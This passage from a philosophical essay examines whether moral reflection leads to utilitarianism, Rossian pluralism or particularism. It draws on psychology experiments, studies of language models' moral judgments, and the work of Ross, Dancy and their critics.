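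On dilemmas like the standard trolley cases, thinking about reasons made almost no difference (0.07 standard deviations). But the fuller analysis found that it made people more sensitive to norms, and two further experiments confirmed this. None of the three experiments gave reliable evidence that it changed people's sensitivity to consequences. In the first experiment, people who were thinking about reasons also expected to have to explain themselves, which may have drawn them to familiar rules that are easy to defend. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning mainly supports utilitarian answers while deontological ones come from intuition.

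### Reflecting behind a veil

A third kind of reflection does favor utilitarian answers. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reported seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first said what they would want in a dilemma if they did not know which of the people affected they would be, and then judged the ordinary version. They made more utilitarian choices than participants who skipped the first step, in a version of Footbridge, a medical dilemma, a decision about self-driving cars and a real choice between charities.

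This is better evidence than the puzzle experiments provide, because the exercise clearly makes people think about the dilemma itself. But it may also favor the utilitarian side. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* quotes Rawls's requirement that people behind the veil judge "solely on the basis of general considerations." Someone who does not know whether she will be on the bridge or on the track is in much the same position as the people in Caspar Hare's suitcases. A deontologist can agree that she should want the push from behind the veil and still think it matters that the actual man on the bridge refuses. The experiments show that people become more utilitarian when they reason from behind the veil, but whether idealized reflection should give that point of view special authority is a moral question.

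### One counterexample

Reflection on cases can also weaken a principle. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) had people judge six short stories. The last story was Transplant for one group and a non-moral story for the control group. Everyone then rated on an unmarked slider how far they agreed that in matters of life and death "you should always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives."

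Of the 195 participants, 67 returned about six hours later and rated the principle again. Those who had read Transplant agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay. People who returned had given about the same initial ratings as those who dropped out.

A second experiment started with 373 people and ended with 117. It repeated the first and added groups who rated the principle only after the delay, to test whether the change depended on being asked about it right away. If one person were picked at random from the control group and one from the readers of Transplant, the control group member would rate the principle higher about 82 percent of the time among people asked immediately, and 67 percent among those asked only after the delay. No effect would be 50 percent, so Transplant apparently affected people's views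 even when nobody had prompted them to compare it with the principle.

Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have thought of killing an innocent person when they read "whatever means necessary." They may therefore have learned from Transplant what the principle implied, rather than changing their minds about a principle they already understood. But seeing what a principle implies is part of reflecting on it, so a utilitarian cannot dismiss the result just because the participants had overlooked an implication.

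A more serious limitation is that the experiments tested revision in only one direction. No group heard a strong argument for saving the most lives and then judged the surgeon, so we don't know whether the principle could have weakened the verdict in the same way. An idealized thinker would also consider explanations of the verdict that might discredit it, such as Chappell's suggestion that people are reacting to recklessness.

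### A semester and a career

Most of these interventions take minutes. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) followed 137 students through a semester of moral philosophy at Princeton and compared them with 62 students who did not take the course. At the start and end of the semester, the students rated 14 controversial practices, such as eating meat, euthanasia and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. The analysis included the 12 practices that the course had covered. On a seven-point scale, the philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more than the control group's.

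The philosophy students reported that they had come to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition. Only the decline in reliance on intuition predicted changes in their views, while greater reliance on deliberation was associated with greater confidence. This gives some support to utilitarians who expect reflection to make people rely less on intuition. But Oktar and colleagues measured how much the students' views changed, not whether they became more utilitarian. Someone who trusts her intuitions less may also have less trust in the intuition behind the principle of benevolence.

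Professional philosophers have reflected for much longer, but they are still sensitive to how a case is presented. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers and other academics on trolley cases and on a choice between two public health programs. In the standard version of the health problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One program will save 200 of them, and the other has a one in three chance of saving everyone. People tend to prefer the first program when it is described this way, but the gamble when they are told that 400 people will die under the first program, which is the same outcome.

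The wording of the health problem and the order of the trolley cases both influenced philosophers' answers at least as much as they influenced other academics'. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of a case did not reduce these effects. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion. These results make it less plausible that experts' judgments about cases are better evidence than other people's. But they do not favor principles over cases, because a 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed.

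Long training has not produced agreement on a theory either. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, support split almost evenly among consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The philosophers were also much less willing than the visitors in the 42-country study to push the man in Footbridge. Philosophers differ from those visitors in many ways besides training, so the gap does not prove that studying ethics makes people less utilitarian. But anyone who expects longer reflection to lead to utilitarianism needs to explain why philosophers, who have reflected longer than the visitors, were less willing to push.

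### Language models

Language models let researchers repeat a deliberation many times and change one thing at a time. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, first individually and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a shared judgment. In each round, every copy rated the acceptability of the proposed act from 1 to 7.

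Across all the dilemmas, being in a group raised the odds of a higher rating by about 36 percent. The odds rose by about 81 percent in dilemmas about direct personal harm, such as Footbridge, but did not change significantly in impersonal ones, such as Switch. All six models showed an increase, though for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three. Human groups also tend to give more utilitarian answers than individuals do, and one study attributed this to greater sensitivity to consequences.

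It is less clear that the models' answers became more utilitarian for utilitarian reasons. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that some models became more impartial, and report a significant overall increase on a scale of impartial concern for everyone's good. But their estimates for each model show a significant decrease for three of the six and no significant increase for any. Five of the six scored significantly higher on a scale measuring acceptance of harm as a means. Groups of Meta's Llama 3.3 also became more favorable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which no utilitarian would recommend. Some of the shift may just be greater permissiveness, as with Gouiran and Cova's reflective participants.

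The experiment also does not compare reflection with no reflection, because the models that answered alone were told to reflect too. Two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and their ratings still rose in groups. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway et al., 2025) tested models on more than 600 trolley problems. It found that the reasoning they wrote before answering tended to appeal to duties, while the explanations they wrote afterward appealed more to outcomes. A model's apparent moral outlook can therefore depend on whether it gives its reasons before or after it answers.

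A model's answers may not express a single outlook. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' answers to related moral questions into logical formulas and checks them for conflicts. In an example about library funding, the answers support equal access for every community but also say that favoring busy branches could be justifiable because it serves more users. If a model shifts between standards like this, it may give a more utilitarian answer after discussion because it switched standards, rather than because it weighed the two against each other.

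Training may explain much of this. Developers train a model to predict human writing, which includes many arguments about trolley problems, and then adjust it to give answers that people rate as helpful and safe. Keshmirian and colleagues expected safety measures to make the models especially sensitive to direct harm. In a long discussion aimed at agreement, that sensitivity could fade, or the copies could go along with one another. Assigning the copies different starting positions, as Keshmirian and colleagues suggest, would help test whether they are conforming. If groups still became more utilitarian when most of their members started out opposed to the sacrifice, conformity would be a poor explanation. But the copies would all have learned from the same text, so their agreement would still not be independent evidence of where idealized reflection leads.

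## Can Ross's unranked duties survive the demand for coherence?

The experiments give little reason to expect that reflection turns people into utilitarians. Reflection might instead leave them with several principles and no formula for combining them. The best-known theory of this kind is *Rossian pluralism*, from Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Critics who call the theory incoherent have meant at least four things: that the duties contradict one another, that they form an unconnected heap, that they give no procedure for making decisions, and that they leave some acts incomparable.

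### Ross's theory

Ross's main opponent was G. E. Moore, who held that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Moore's view, *ideal utilitarianism*, counts other things besides pleasure as good. Ross replied that people who keep a promise usually think about the promise, not about how much good will come of keeping it. He proposed a list of duties, "without claiming completeness or finality for it":

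- Fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise to tell the truth in conversation.
- Reparation: making up for wrongs one has done.
- Gratitude: returning services one has received.
- Justice: bringing people's happiness into line with their merit.
- Beneficence: making other people more virtuous, more intelligent or happier.
- Self-improvement: making oneself more virtuous or intelligent.
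- Non-maleficence: not injuring others.

Each of Ross's duties is a *pro tanto duty*, which always has some weight but which other duties can outweigh. Ross called these duties "prima facie" and apologized for the phrase, because it suggests a first impression that might turn out to be false, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation. Gravity always pulls on a body, but how the body moves depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, having promised to do something always counts in favor of doing it, but whether one ought to do it depends on everything else that matters about the act.

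Ross and Moore would both break a promise to meet a friend for a trivial purpose in order to prevent a serious accident. To show where their theories differ, Ross imagined that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. If everything else is equal, Moore's theory requires doing so. Ross thought only a much larger difference could justify breaking the promise.

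A utilitarian can answer that everything else is never equal, because keeping promises strengthens trust and breaking them weakens it. Suppose that keeping this promise adds 20 units of trust and breaking it destroys 30. Keeping it then produces 1,020 units and breaking it only 971. But Ross pointed out that we can raise the benefit the other person gets if the promise is broken. If that benefit is 1,051 units, breaking the promise produces 1,021, and the utilitarian must again break it for a single extra unit. Ross also thought that if two men were dying alone together, a promise one had made to the other would still bind him, even though keeping or breaking it could not affect public trust.

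The numbers clarify the disagreement but do not settle it, since a utilitarian can accept that one unit is enough. Ross thought that reflection would count against this answer. He held that the basic duties are self-evident, as mathematical axioms are. A child sees that two matches and two more make four, then sees the same with balls on a wire, and eventually grasps that two and two always make four. People likewise notice that a particular promise counts in favor of an act and later understand that every promise does. This takes maturity and attention, and Ross could offer no proof to readers who still disagreed, only ask them to reflect again. He reported that he had genuinely tried to give up the independent force of promises and had failed. But benevolence seemed self-evident to Sidgwick, who also reflected with great care.

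Ross claimed no such certainty for verdicts about what to do. He thought that every act has effects nobody can foresee and that no rule combines the considerations for and against it. He compared reaching a verdict to judging the beauty of a poem, which readers do not deduce from its particular merits and flaws. In Transplant, he would be certain that killing the young man counts against operating and that saving five people counts in favor, but he would hold only as a probable opinion that the surgeon may not operate. Like the utilitarians, Ross was surer of general principles than of verdicts, although he thought people learn the principles from cases.

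### Do the duties contradict one another?

Absolute duties can contradict one another. Suppose a murderer asks where your friend is hiding, and only a lie will save her. If you must never lie and must always save a friend's life when you can, you have to break one of the rules. Assuming nobody has a duty to do the impossible, the rules cannot both be true.

Ross's duties avoid this problem because they state only what counts for or against an act. Your answer can be a lie, which counts against it, and also save your friend, which counts in its favor. A duty also keeps its force when a stronger one outweighs it. Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, contrasts Ross with the eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price, who wrote as if a greater good could cancel an obligation. For Ross, someone who rightly breaks a promise still owes the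 other person some kind of amends.

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker thought that the regret people feel after choosing correctly supports pluralism, because if only one thing mattered, no one would have reason to regret choosing more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) reports Thomas Hurka's reply that someone who rightly gives ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another can still regret that the other gets nothing. This explains the regret but not why anyone would owe amends. A utilitarian would have to say that making amends has good effects, which brings back the dispute about promises.

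### Is the list a heap?

In 1931, the philosopher H. W. B. Joseph objected to views like Ross's that our obligations "are not a heap of unrelated obligations." McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, answers that Ross systematizes ordinary morality much as utilitarians do, by deriving many duties from a few. The duty to obey the law, for example, comes from gratitude for what the state provides, an implicit promise to obey, and the good that laws do. A very bad government does not promote the general good, so beneficence gives its citizens no reason to obey.

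The duty not to lie is also derivative, because lies usually injure people and break the implicit promise to tell the truth. McNaughton suggests that this explains why nothing counts against lying in the card game Cheat, where all the players have agreed to it and nobody is harmed. A bare list that included "do not lie" could not explain this exception.

Ross used similar arguments to shorten his own list. He held that happiness in proportion to merit is itself a good, so the duty to produce good already covers justice. That duty also covers self-improvement, since virtue and knowledge are equally good in oneself and in others. This leaves fidelity, reparation, gratitude, beneficence and non-maleficence. Critics can challenge this shorter list by showing that one of these duties derives from another, or that the list omits a duty that none of them can explain.

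Joseph could still object that the remaining five duties are unconnected. McNaughton replies that Euclid's geometry has five axioms and nobody thinks it unsystematic, because the axioms work together. But we can prove theorems from Euclid's axioms, whereas we cannot deduce what someone should do from Ross's duties, even when we know all the facts.

McNaughton also looks for other connections among the duties. Ross groups some of them by whether they arise from one's own past acts or from other people's. This grouping does not explain why other people's past kindness creates a duty of gratitude but their past wrongs create no duty of revenge. David Phillips finds more unity by treating fidelity, reparation and gratitude as *intensifiers*. If you could give the same benefit to a stranger or to someone who once helped you, gratitude strengthens your reason to help the person who helped you.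 Non-maleficence does not fit this pattern, so Phillips drops it from the list and explains the special badness of harming people by the vicious attitude involved. But if that attitude is just another evil, a person might reduce the total amount of this evil by harming one person to stop several others from harming people. The shorter list is more unified, but it weakens the prohibition on harming people, which Ross considered more stringent than the duty to help them.

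The trolley cases show that even the full list of duties explains less than it seems to. In both Switch and Transplant, beneficence favors acting by four lives, while non-maleficence counts against killing the one. To get the usual verdicts, non-maleficence must weigh less than four lives in Switch and more than four in Transplant. Ross can say this without contradiction because he lets a duty's weight vary with the circumstances. But then judgment, rather than any of the five duties, explains why the cases differ. A pluralist could add a duty not to use someone's body without consent, but if every new pair of cases required another duty, Joseph's complaint would be justified.

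### Deciding without a formula

Rawls objected that rational discussion ends when a view has no way to weigh its principles against one another, and he called such a view "half a conception." Ross had already answered that his opponents were no better off. An ideal utilitarian choosing between knowledge and pleasure has only an opinion about which good is greater, and a hedonist cannot trace all the pleasures and pains an act will cause.

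This answer works well for actual people, but idealization weakens it. If a hedonist has complete information and pleasure and pain are measurable, her theory determines what to do. A Rossian with the same information still has to judge whether the promise outweighs the extra good. Ross's reply still works only against utilitarians who recognize several goods and have no formula for comparing them.

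Ross did offer some general guidance, holding that keeping promises normally comes before benevolence and that the duty not to harm people is more stringent than the duty to help them. McNaughton notes that part of this follows from the duties being distinct. If killing one person would save one other, the gain and the loss cancel out, so beneficence favors neither choice and non-maleficence decides the matter without any ranking of duties. But in Transplant beneficence favors killing, so Ross needs the further claim that non-maleficence outweighs the net gain of four lives.

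McNaughton suggests a stronger view, on which no benefit could justify a very serious harm such as killing an innocent child. This would settle Transplant, but it would also seem to forbid the bystander from diverting the trolley in Switch, and it would bring back absolutists' problems with risk.

Fixed rankings can also give implausible verdicts. Rawls gave his principle of basic rights priority over his principle for distributing social benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) raises the objection that a massive benefit to the worst-off might justify a trivial violation of a right. Ross adopted a rigid ranking in his own theory of value, where any amount of virtue is better than any amount of pleasure. Skelton finds it implausible that avoiding a small loss of virtue could matter more than preventing any amount of pain, and prefers the flexibility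 of Ross's theory of duty. A pluralist can reasonably accept less guidance to avoid such results, but she should then admit that her principles fall short of Rawls's aim of determining every verdict.

### When neither act is better

A theory can rank every act without a fixed ranking of duties. A judge at a flower show can rank all the entries without a rule about whether color matters more than shape. Ross assumed that acts are comparable in this way. He defined the right act as the available act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

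The philosopher Ruth Chang calls two things *incommensurable* if no common unit measures them both, and *incomparable* if no comparison, such as "better than" or "equally good," holds between them. Ross's duties have no common unit, but the acts they favor may still be comparable.

A separate argument, the *small-improvement argument*, is that sometimes neither of two acts is better and yet they are not equally good. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and a flood shelter then asks for volunteers. She thinks hard and concludes that neither choice is better. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. Now suppose she could borrow a van, which would save her friend an hour. Helping with the van is better than helping without it, but it still does not seem better than working at the shelter. If it isn't, the two original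 choices were not equally good.

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) uses this argument to defend a fourth relation, being "on a par," that can hold between, say, a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Others conclude that such options are incomparable. A skeptic can say that one choice is better and the woman just does not know which. Idealized reflection would remove some of her uncertainty, such as doubts about how many volunteers the shelter needs. But she might know exactly who would benefit and by how much and still find that neither choice is better, so the skeptic cannot dismiss the argument by appealing to her ignorance.

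If the argument succeeds, her ranking violates the completeness axiom, so Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to her. But an incomplete ranking exposes her to a version of the money pump that doesn't require cyclic preferences. Suppose she has reserved the van. She gives it up to work at the shelter, which is no worse than helping her friend with the van. She then goes back to helping her friend, which is no worse than working at the shelter, but somebody else has taken the van. Her friend has lost an hour, and nobody has gained anything.

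She might try to avoid this by switching only when the new choice is better than her current one. She would then keep the van and help her friend. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this rule fails when the improvement comes later. Suppose she has no van, but if she signs up at the shelter, someone there will offer to lend her one and release her to help her friend. Since the shelter is not better than helping her friend, under this rule she would not sign up, and so would not get the van. The commenter nevertheless rejects the claim that only someone who maximizes utility can avoid such losses.

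She can avoid both losses by planning ahead and remembering what she has given up. Before choosing, she rules out any plan worse than another available plan. After choosing, she refuses any option worse than one she has already turned down. In the original sequence, she can give up the van and stay at the shelter. In the later one, she can either sign up and accept the van or stay at the shelter.

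This solution makes her choice depend on the past. Once she has given up the van, she must not return to her friend without it, although someone who had never had a van could choose either option. *Money-Pump Arguments* rules this out by assuming that only what can still happen matters to rational choice. Rossians have reason to doubt that assumption, since promises, past wrongs and past favors all matter in their theory. Turning down a van is not a promise, so this does not prove that her policy is rational. But the money pump cannot refute her without a premise that she has independent grounds to question.

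She still has to choose between her friend and the shelter. Joseph Raz holds that reasons often only make options eligible, and that a person can then simply choose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this plausible for choosing between a banana and a pear, but less plausible for a moral choice, which would then seem arbitrary. Utilitarians can also break ties arbitrarily, but exact ties should be rare. If pluralism leaves many serious conflicts without a better option, it gives less guidance than people expect from morality, even though a person can choose either option without being inconsistent.

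### Hooker's and Audi's unifications

A deeper principle could connect Ross's duties and perhaps also determine their weights. The ideal utilitarian W. A. Pickard-Cambridge tried to show that producing good could be that principle for promises. Suppose someone promises to replace a violin string by four o'clock tomorrow, but the violinist falls ill and can never play again. Ross said that both people had assumed the promise would lapse in such a case. Pickard-Cambridge could reply that they assumed this because keeping the promise would do no good.

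This explains some limits on promises, but Ross answered with another case. A dying man leaves his property with someone who promises to pass it on to a third person, who knows nothing of the arrangement. A fourth person could make better use of the property, and nobody would ever find out. If all that matters is how much good is produced, the fourth person should get it, a conclusion Ross thought outrageous.

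Hooker's rule consequentialism handles the case better, because it evaluates a whole moral code rather than each act. A code that let people redirect property whenever they saw a better use for it would make it hard to trust anyone with a bequest. The best code probably forbids this, and it would also forbid breaking a promise for one extra unit of good. Hooker claims that his principle fits our convictions about cases as well as Ross's theory does, and explains the duties Ross leaves unexplained.

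Hooker's rule consequentialism could also explain the weights of Ross's duties. On this view, a promise should have whatever weight against benevolence would produce the best results if people generally accepted it. But a code that ordinary people can learn cannot include an exact weight for every conflict, so they would still need judgment. If the best code turned out to permit something clearly wrong, Hooker would have to accept that implication or revise his principle, whereas Ross could just adjust the weights. Because Ross's theory can be adjusted in this way, it gains less support from matching our verdicts about cases.

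Hooker's critics, whom Brand-Ballard takes seriously, also doubt that a consequentialist principle gives the right reasons. In *Recalcitrant Pluralism*, Stratton-Lake connects the reason we ought to do something with what moves a good person to do it and with what others may resent if we don't. When you break a promise to a friend, she resents it because you promised her, not because the best moral code forbids it. If the code were the real reason, she would seem to be resenting the wrong thing.

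McNaughton's account of derivative duties suggests an answer. He argues that an act can be wrong because it is a lie, even though the duty not to lie comes from more basic duties. Similarly, your act could be wrong because it breaks a promise, while Hooker's principle explains why promises matter. People could still reason from the duty of fidelity, but they could no longer hold, as Ross does, that it is basic. Hooker, unlike Ross, would have to give up the duty if its general acceptance stopped having good results.

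Robert Audi's proposal is less of a threat to Ross. He suggests that the duties may be self-evident and also follow from a more general theory, such as Kant's. For example, a lying promise treats someone merely as a means, and helping people in need treats them as ends. A person could then know each duty in two ways, just as someone can see that a simple theorem is true and also prove it. If she lost confidence in the Kantian derivation, she would not have to give up the duty.

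But insofar as the duties stand on their own, Kant's principle is not needed to justify them. It might explain what they have in common, although McNaughton wonders whether duties with a single source would still be distinct. It also does not clearly determine how much weight each duty has. It supports the verdict on Transplant, since the surgeon uses the young man as a means, but in the looping-track case most people approve of using someone as a means to stop the trolley. A Kantian would have to reject that judgment or explain why the case is different.

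### What better reflection could add

Ross's theory can be logically consistent, and people who follow it can avoid pointless losses if they plan carefully. It also organizes ordinary duties to a considerable degree. However, it fails the stricter demand that principles and facts together determine what to do. Better information would not remove this failure, but reflection can in other ways improve how people weigh their duties.

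One way to make judgments coherent is to compare verdicts across cases. Suppose a person would break a promise worth 1,000 units to produce 1,200 for someone else, but would keep an equally serious promise when the alternative was worth 1,300. If she finds no relevant difference between the cases, she must change at least one of these judgments. After many such comparisons, she might find that she always breaks promises of this kind when the alternative is worth more than about 1,250 units. Her judgments would then be consistent, although she started without a formula.

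She could also ask where her judgments came from. Ross allowed that historical inquiry might reveal some strong moral repulsions to be "relics of a bygone system of totems and fetishes." He thought only convictions that better survive reflection could overturn other convictions, but people can use what they learn about a judgment's origins when deciding whether it survives.

None of this guarantees agreement. Another person could be just as consistent and well informed but keep promises of the same kind until the alternative reached 1,500 units. Ross believed there is a fact about which of them is right, since he thought moral truths are as objective as those of mathematics. But his theory gives them no way to find it except to keep reflecting. If all idealized people eventually settled on the same weights, they could perhaps state them as a principle, which would be more systematic than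 Ross's list. Ross would not have minded, since he objected to "a hastily reached simplicity" and wrote that if further reflection found a perfect logical basis for the duties, "so much the better."

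## Do particularists show that ethics needs no system?

Ross thought that no rule settles how to weigh duties in a particular case, but that each duty always counts. *Particularists*, the best known of whom is the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, go further and deny that sound moral judgment depends on any true principles. If Dancy is right, someone could reflect perfectly and end up with no moral theory.

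### Dancy's argument

Dancy starts from *holism about reasons*, the claim that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, first illustrates this with beliefs. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue, rather than an outweighed reason to believe that it is red. Dancy thinks reasons for action also vary in this way, and sees no good argument that moral reasons are an exception.

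Wiping a sweating man's brow is considerate, which is normally a reason to do it. But suppose he is sweating because he is torturing a prisoner. Dancy and a follower of Ross would agree that nobody should wipe his brow, but they would disagree about why. On Dancy's view, the man's discomfort gives nobody any reason to help him. A follower of Ross would say that relieving discomfort still counts slightly in favor of helping him, but that much stronger reasons outweigh it.

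A principle like Ross's holds that a feature always counts the same way, either for or against an act, so the principle is false if the feature can count differently in different cases. Dancy concludes that moral thought does not depend on such principles, because people can recognize the reasons in each case without them. He allows that a few features might always count the same way, but denies that morality needs such features.

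In *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's 2004 book of the same name, Chappell (2005; not the utilitarian Richard Yetter Chappell) objects that this conclusion is too easy to accept if read literally. People can obviously make some moral judgments without principles, just as someone could type a novel with her elbows. Chappell therefore takes Dancy to mean that people can judge *well* without them.

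Dancy also challenges Ross's account of how people learn the duties. Ross held that someone who sees that one promise counts can come to see that every promise does. Dancy asks what in that one case could tell her this. The usual answer is that a feature matters in a case if it would decide any case where nothing else was relevant. But this is true of every feature, even the color of the surgeon's shoes, since anything would decide a case if it were the only thing that mattered. Dancy compares the test to judging a football player's contribution by imagining the match with no other players on the field. The objection defeats the usual answer, but Ross could say instead that anyone who understands why one promise counts already understands something about promising.

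Dancy's counterexamples to Ross are less decisive than he suggests. In one, someone promises not to keep her next three promises, then promises to meet a friend. Dancy would say that the second promise may be no reason to go, or even a reason not to. But a Rossian can say that the two promises conflict, each with its usual force. The torturer is a better example, though it is hard to tell a very weak reason from no reason at all. For Ross, someone who rightly breaks a promise still owes amends, and nobody owes a torturer amends for leaving him to sweat. That slightly favors Dancy, but failing in a trivial duty to help might require no amends either.

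### Principles that state their own conditions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that even if Dancy is right about the torturer, holism does not support particularism, because a feature's importance may vary according to rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives their example of Kant. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happier counts in its favor if the happiness is compatible with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Kant would then be a holist about happiness, even though he firmly believed in moral principles. We could handle the torturer similarly, with the principle that relieving someone's discomfort counts in favor of an act unless the discomfort comes from wronging somebody.

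In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity discusses an intermediate view, on which some features count in favor of one act and against another, while others always count the same way. Its defenders have to answer the argument that a feature cannot count in favor of any act unless it counts in favor of every act that has it. Cullity points out that they cannot reply that all reasons vary, because they hold that some do not.

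Dancy replies that if holism is true, any true principles would be "cosmic accidents." McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on the nature of goodness. If being good is the same as being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasures are never good. In a review, Chappell turns the charge against Dancy. If every imaginable killing of an innocent person has something against it, and no circumstance could change this, the particularist must either call it an astounding fluke or admit that there is a reason for it, which would amount to a principle.

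Dancy's other reply is that the conditions added to such principles are not themselves reasons. A promise may give no reason to act if the promised act is immoral, so the defender of principles adds an exception. It may also give no reason if someone extracted it by threats, which requires another exception, and there may always be more. If you promised to help a friend move house, your promise gives you a reason to help, and the fact that she did not threaten you is no further reason. Dancy calls the absence of threats an *enabling condition*, something that must hold for the promise to be a reason. The finished principle therefore guarantees that there is a reason somewhere among its conditions, and he sees no need for such guarantees.

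The distinction seems right, and it is a good answer to philosophers who say that the promise and all its conditions together form one large reason. But a principle can make the same distinction. "If you promised freely, and the act is not immoral, then your promise is a reason to do it" does not imply that promising freely is an extra reason. Dancy's remaining worry is that the list of exceptions may never end. Richard Holton accepts something like this in a view he calls principled particularism, on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all.

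A principle can also allow for exceptions without listing them. Mark Lance and Margaret Little suggest that "lying is wrong" means that lying is wrong under normal conditions, which exclude games where deception is part of the fun. Pekka Väyrynen defends *hedged principles*, on which a feature counts as long as whatever normally gives it its importance is present. Suppose promises matter because they are freely given assurances that other people can rely on. A promise made at gunpoint then falls outside the principle, even though the principle doesn't list coercion as an exception. But unless we can say what gives a feature its importance, we learn little from a hedged principle about when the feature counts.

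Dancy denies that generalizations like Lance and Little's are principles, because they do not determine or explain the status of every act or guide us in exceptional cases. Chappell objects in a review that by this standard even Elizabeth Anscombe, who firmly defended absolute prohibitions, would be a particularist. Dancy's standard does rule out Ross's hope of basic duties without exceptions, and any theory meant to yield every verdict. But someone can reject such theories and still rely on many rough principles. The disagreement is then largely about how many principles there are and how much moral thought depends on them, and Dancy allowed that the truth might lie in between.

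Selim Berker thinks that particularism threatens the idea of a reason. Particularists typically hold that no finite formula can turn all the reasons in a case into a verdict. If reasons added up like weights, "counts in favor" would mean that a consideration adds weight to one side. Berker argues that without any formula, the phrase is a metaphor nobody can explain. If particularists accept a formula to avoid this problem, they have to accept many exceptionless principles. They could answer that people understand "counts in favor" well enough without a definition, but they would then be treating as basic an idea that their own view makes harder to understand.

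### Learning from a limited number of cases

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue against particularism by appealing to how people learn to make moral judgments. They begin with someone who judges an act wrong on hearing that it broke a promise. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges the act right. Finally she learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again. Each time, she responds to a fact that she could describe without moral language.

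People learn to judge whether acts are right from a limited number of cases, and can then judge new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there must be a pattern connecting the facts with the verdicts. If right acts had nothing in common that a description could capture, people couldn't learn anything from one case that they could apply to the next.

Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts determine whether an act is right, such as whether the agent had made a promise and whether a life was at stake. These facts can combine in 2<sup>20</sup> ways, or just over a million. If the verdicts followed no pattern and were as often "right" as "wrong," someone who knew the verdict for 1,000 combinations could only guess at the rest. Particularists and their opponents generally agree that people have moral knowledge and can extend it to new cases, so the verdicts must follow some pattern.

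A particularist can accept this and deny that the pattern is a usable principle. Someone who understands 1,000 cases might judge each new case by how closely it resembles them. Her verdicts would depend on the facts in a regular way, but the shortest full statement of that regularity might have to list all 1,000 cases and explain which resemblances matter. Even defenders of principles agree that a table matching every possible situation with a verdict would not be a principle, since it would include many irrelevant facts and explain nothing.

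Dancy compares moral competence to knowing how to use the word "and." Competent speakers understand it in "two and two make four" and in a parent's "And what do you think you are doing?" He thinks they have learned a range of uses that share no core meaning. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows the kinds of difference it can make and can recognize new kinds.

But people often follow rules they cannot state. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is compatible with grammar having rules. So the fact that good judges cannot state their principles is weak evidence that there are none. McKeever and Ridge add that a person could judge reliably in every new situation only if a finite number of reasons and conditions interacted in regular ways. Critics answer that nobody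 is that reliable, and that even a wise person may fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances. This is a good reply about actual people, but it is less help to a particularist who expects an idealized thinker to judge every case correctly.

The pattern argument does not favor simple theories over complicated ones. Ross's duties, with many exceptions, would also make morality learnable. Utilitarians therefore need a further reason, such as an argument from parsimony, to think the pattern is as simple as their principle.

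### Williams and Baier against theory

Other philosophers, called *anti-theorists*, oppose the whole project of giving a systematic account of correct moral thought, and their arguments do not rely on holism. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams complained that theorists assume we have too many ethical ideas, when the problem now is that we have too few. On this view, a theory that replaced ideas such as courage, cruelty and gratitude with total well-being would leave people less able to understand their situations.

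Keeping these richer ideas may still commit people to some principles. The philosopher Roger Crisp holds that an act's honesty or generosity always counts in its favor. Rebecca Stangl thinks only vices always count the same way. Cruelty always counts against an act, but mercy can make an act worse, for example if it leads someone to fall badly short of what justice requires. Dancy denies even that vices are constant, because he thinks a situation sometimes calls for a cruel response. If Stangl is right, several principles about vices are true, but they need not form a system from which anyone could derive what to do.

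Williams and Annette Baier also criticized reflective equilibrium. Williams objected that, as Rawls used it, the method did not produce principles everyone could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that Williams was confusing the method with the choice behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, which is the part of the theory meant to produce principles for a whole society. Baier was not satisfied with a theory that fit all her own considered judgments if other people's judgments required a different one.

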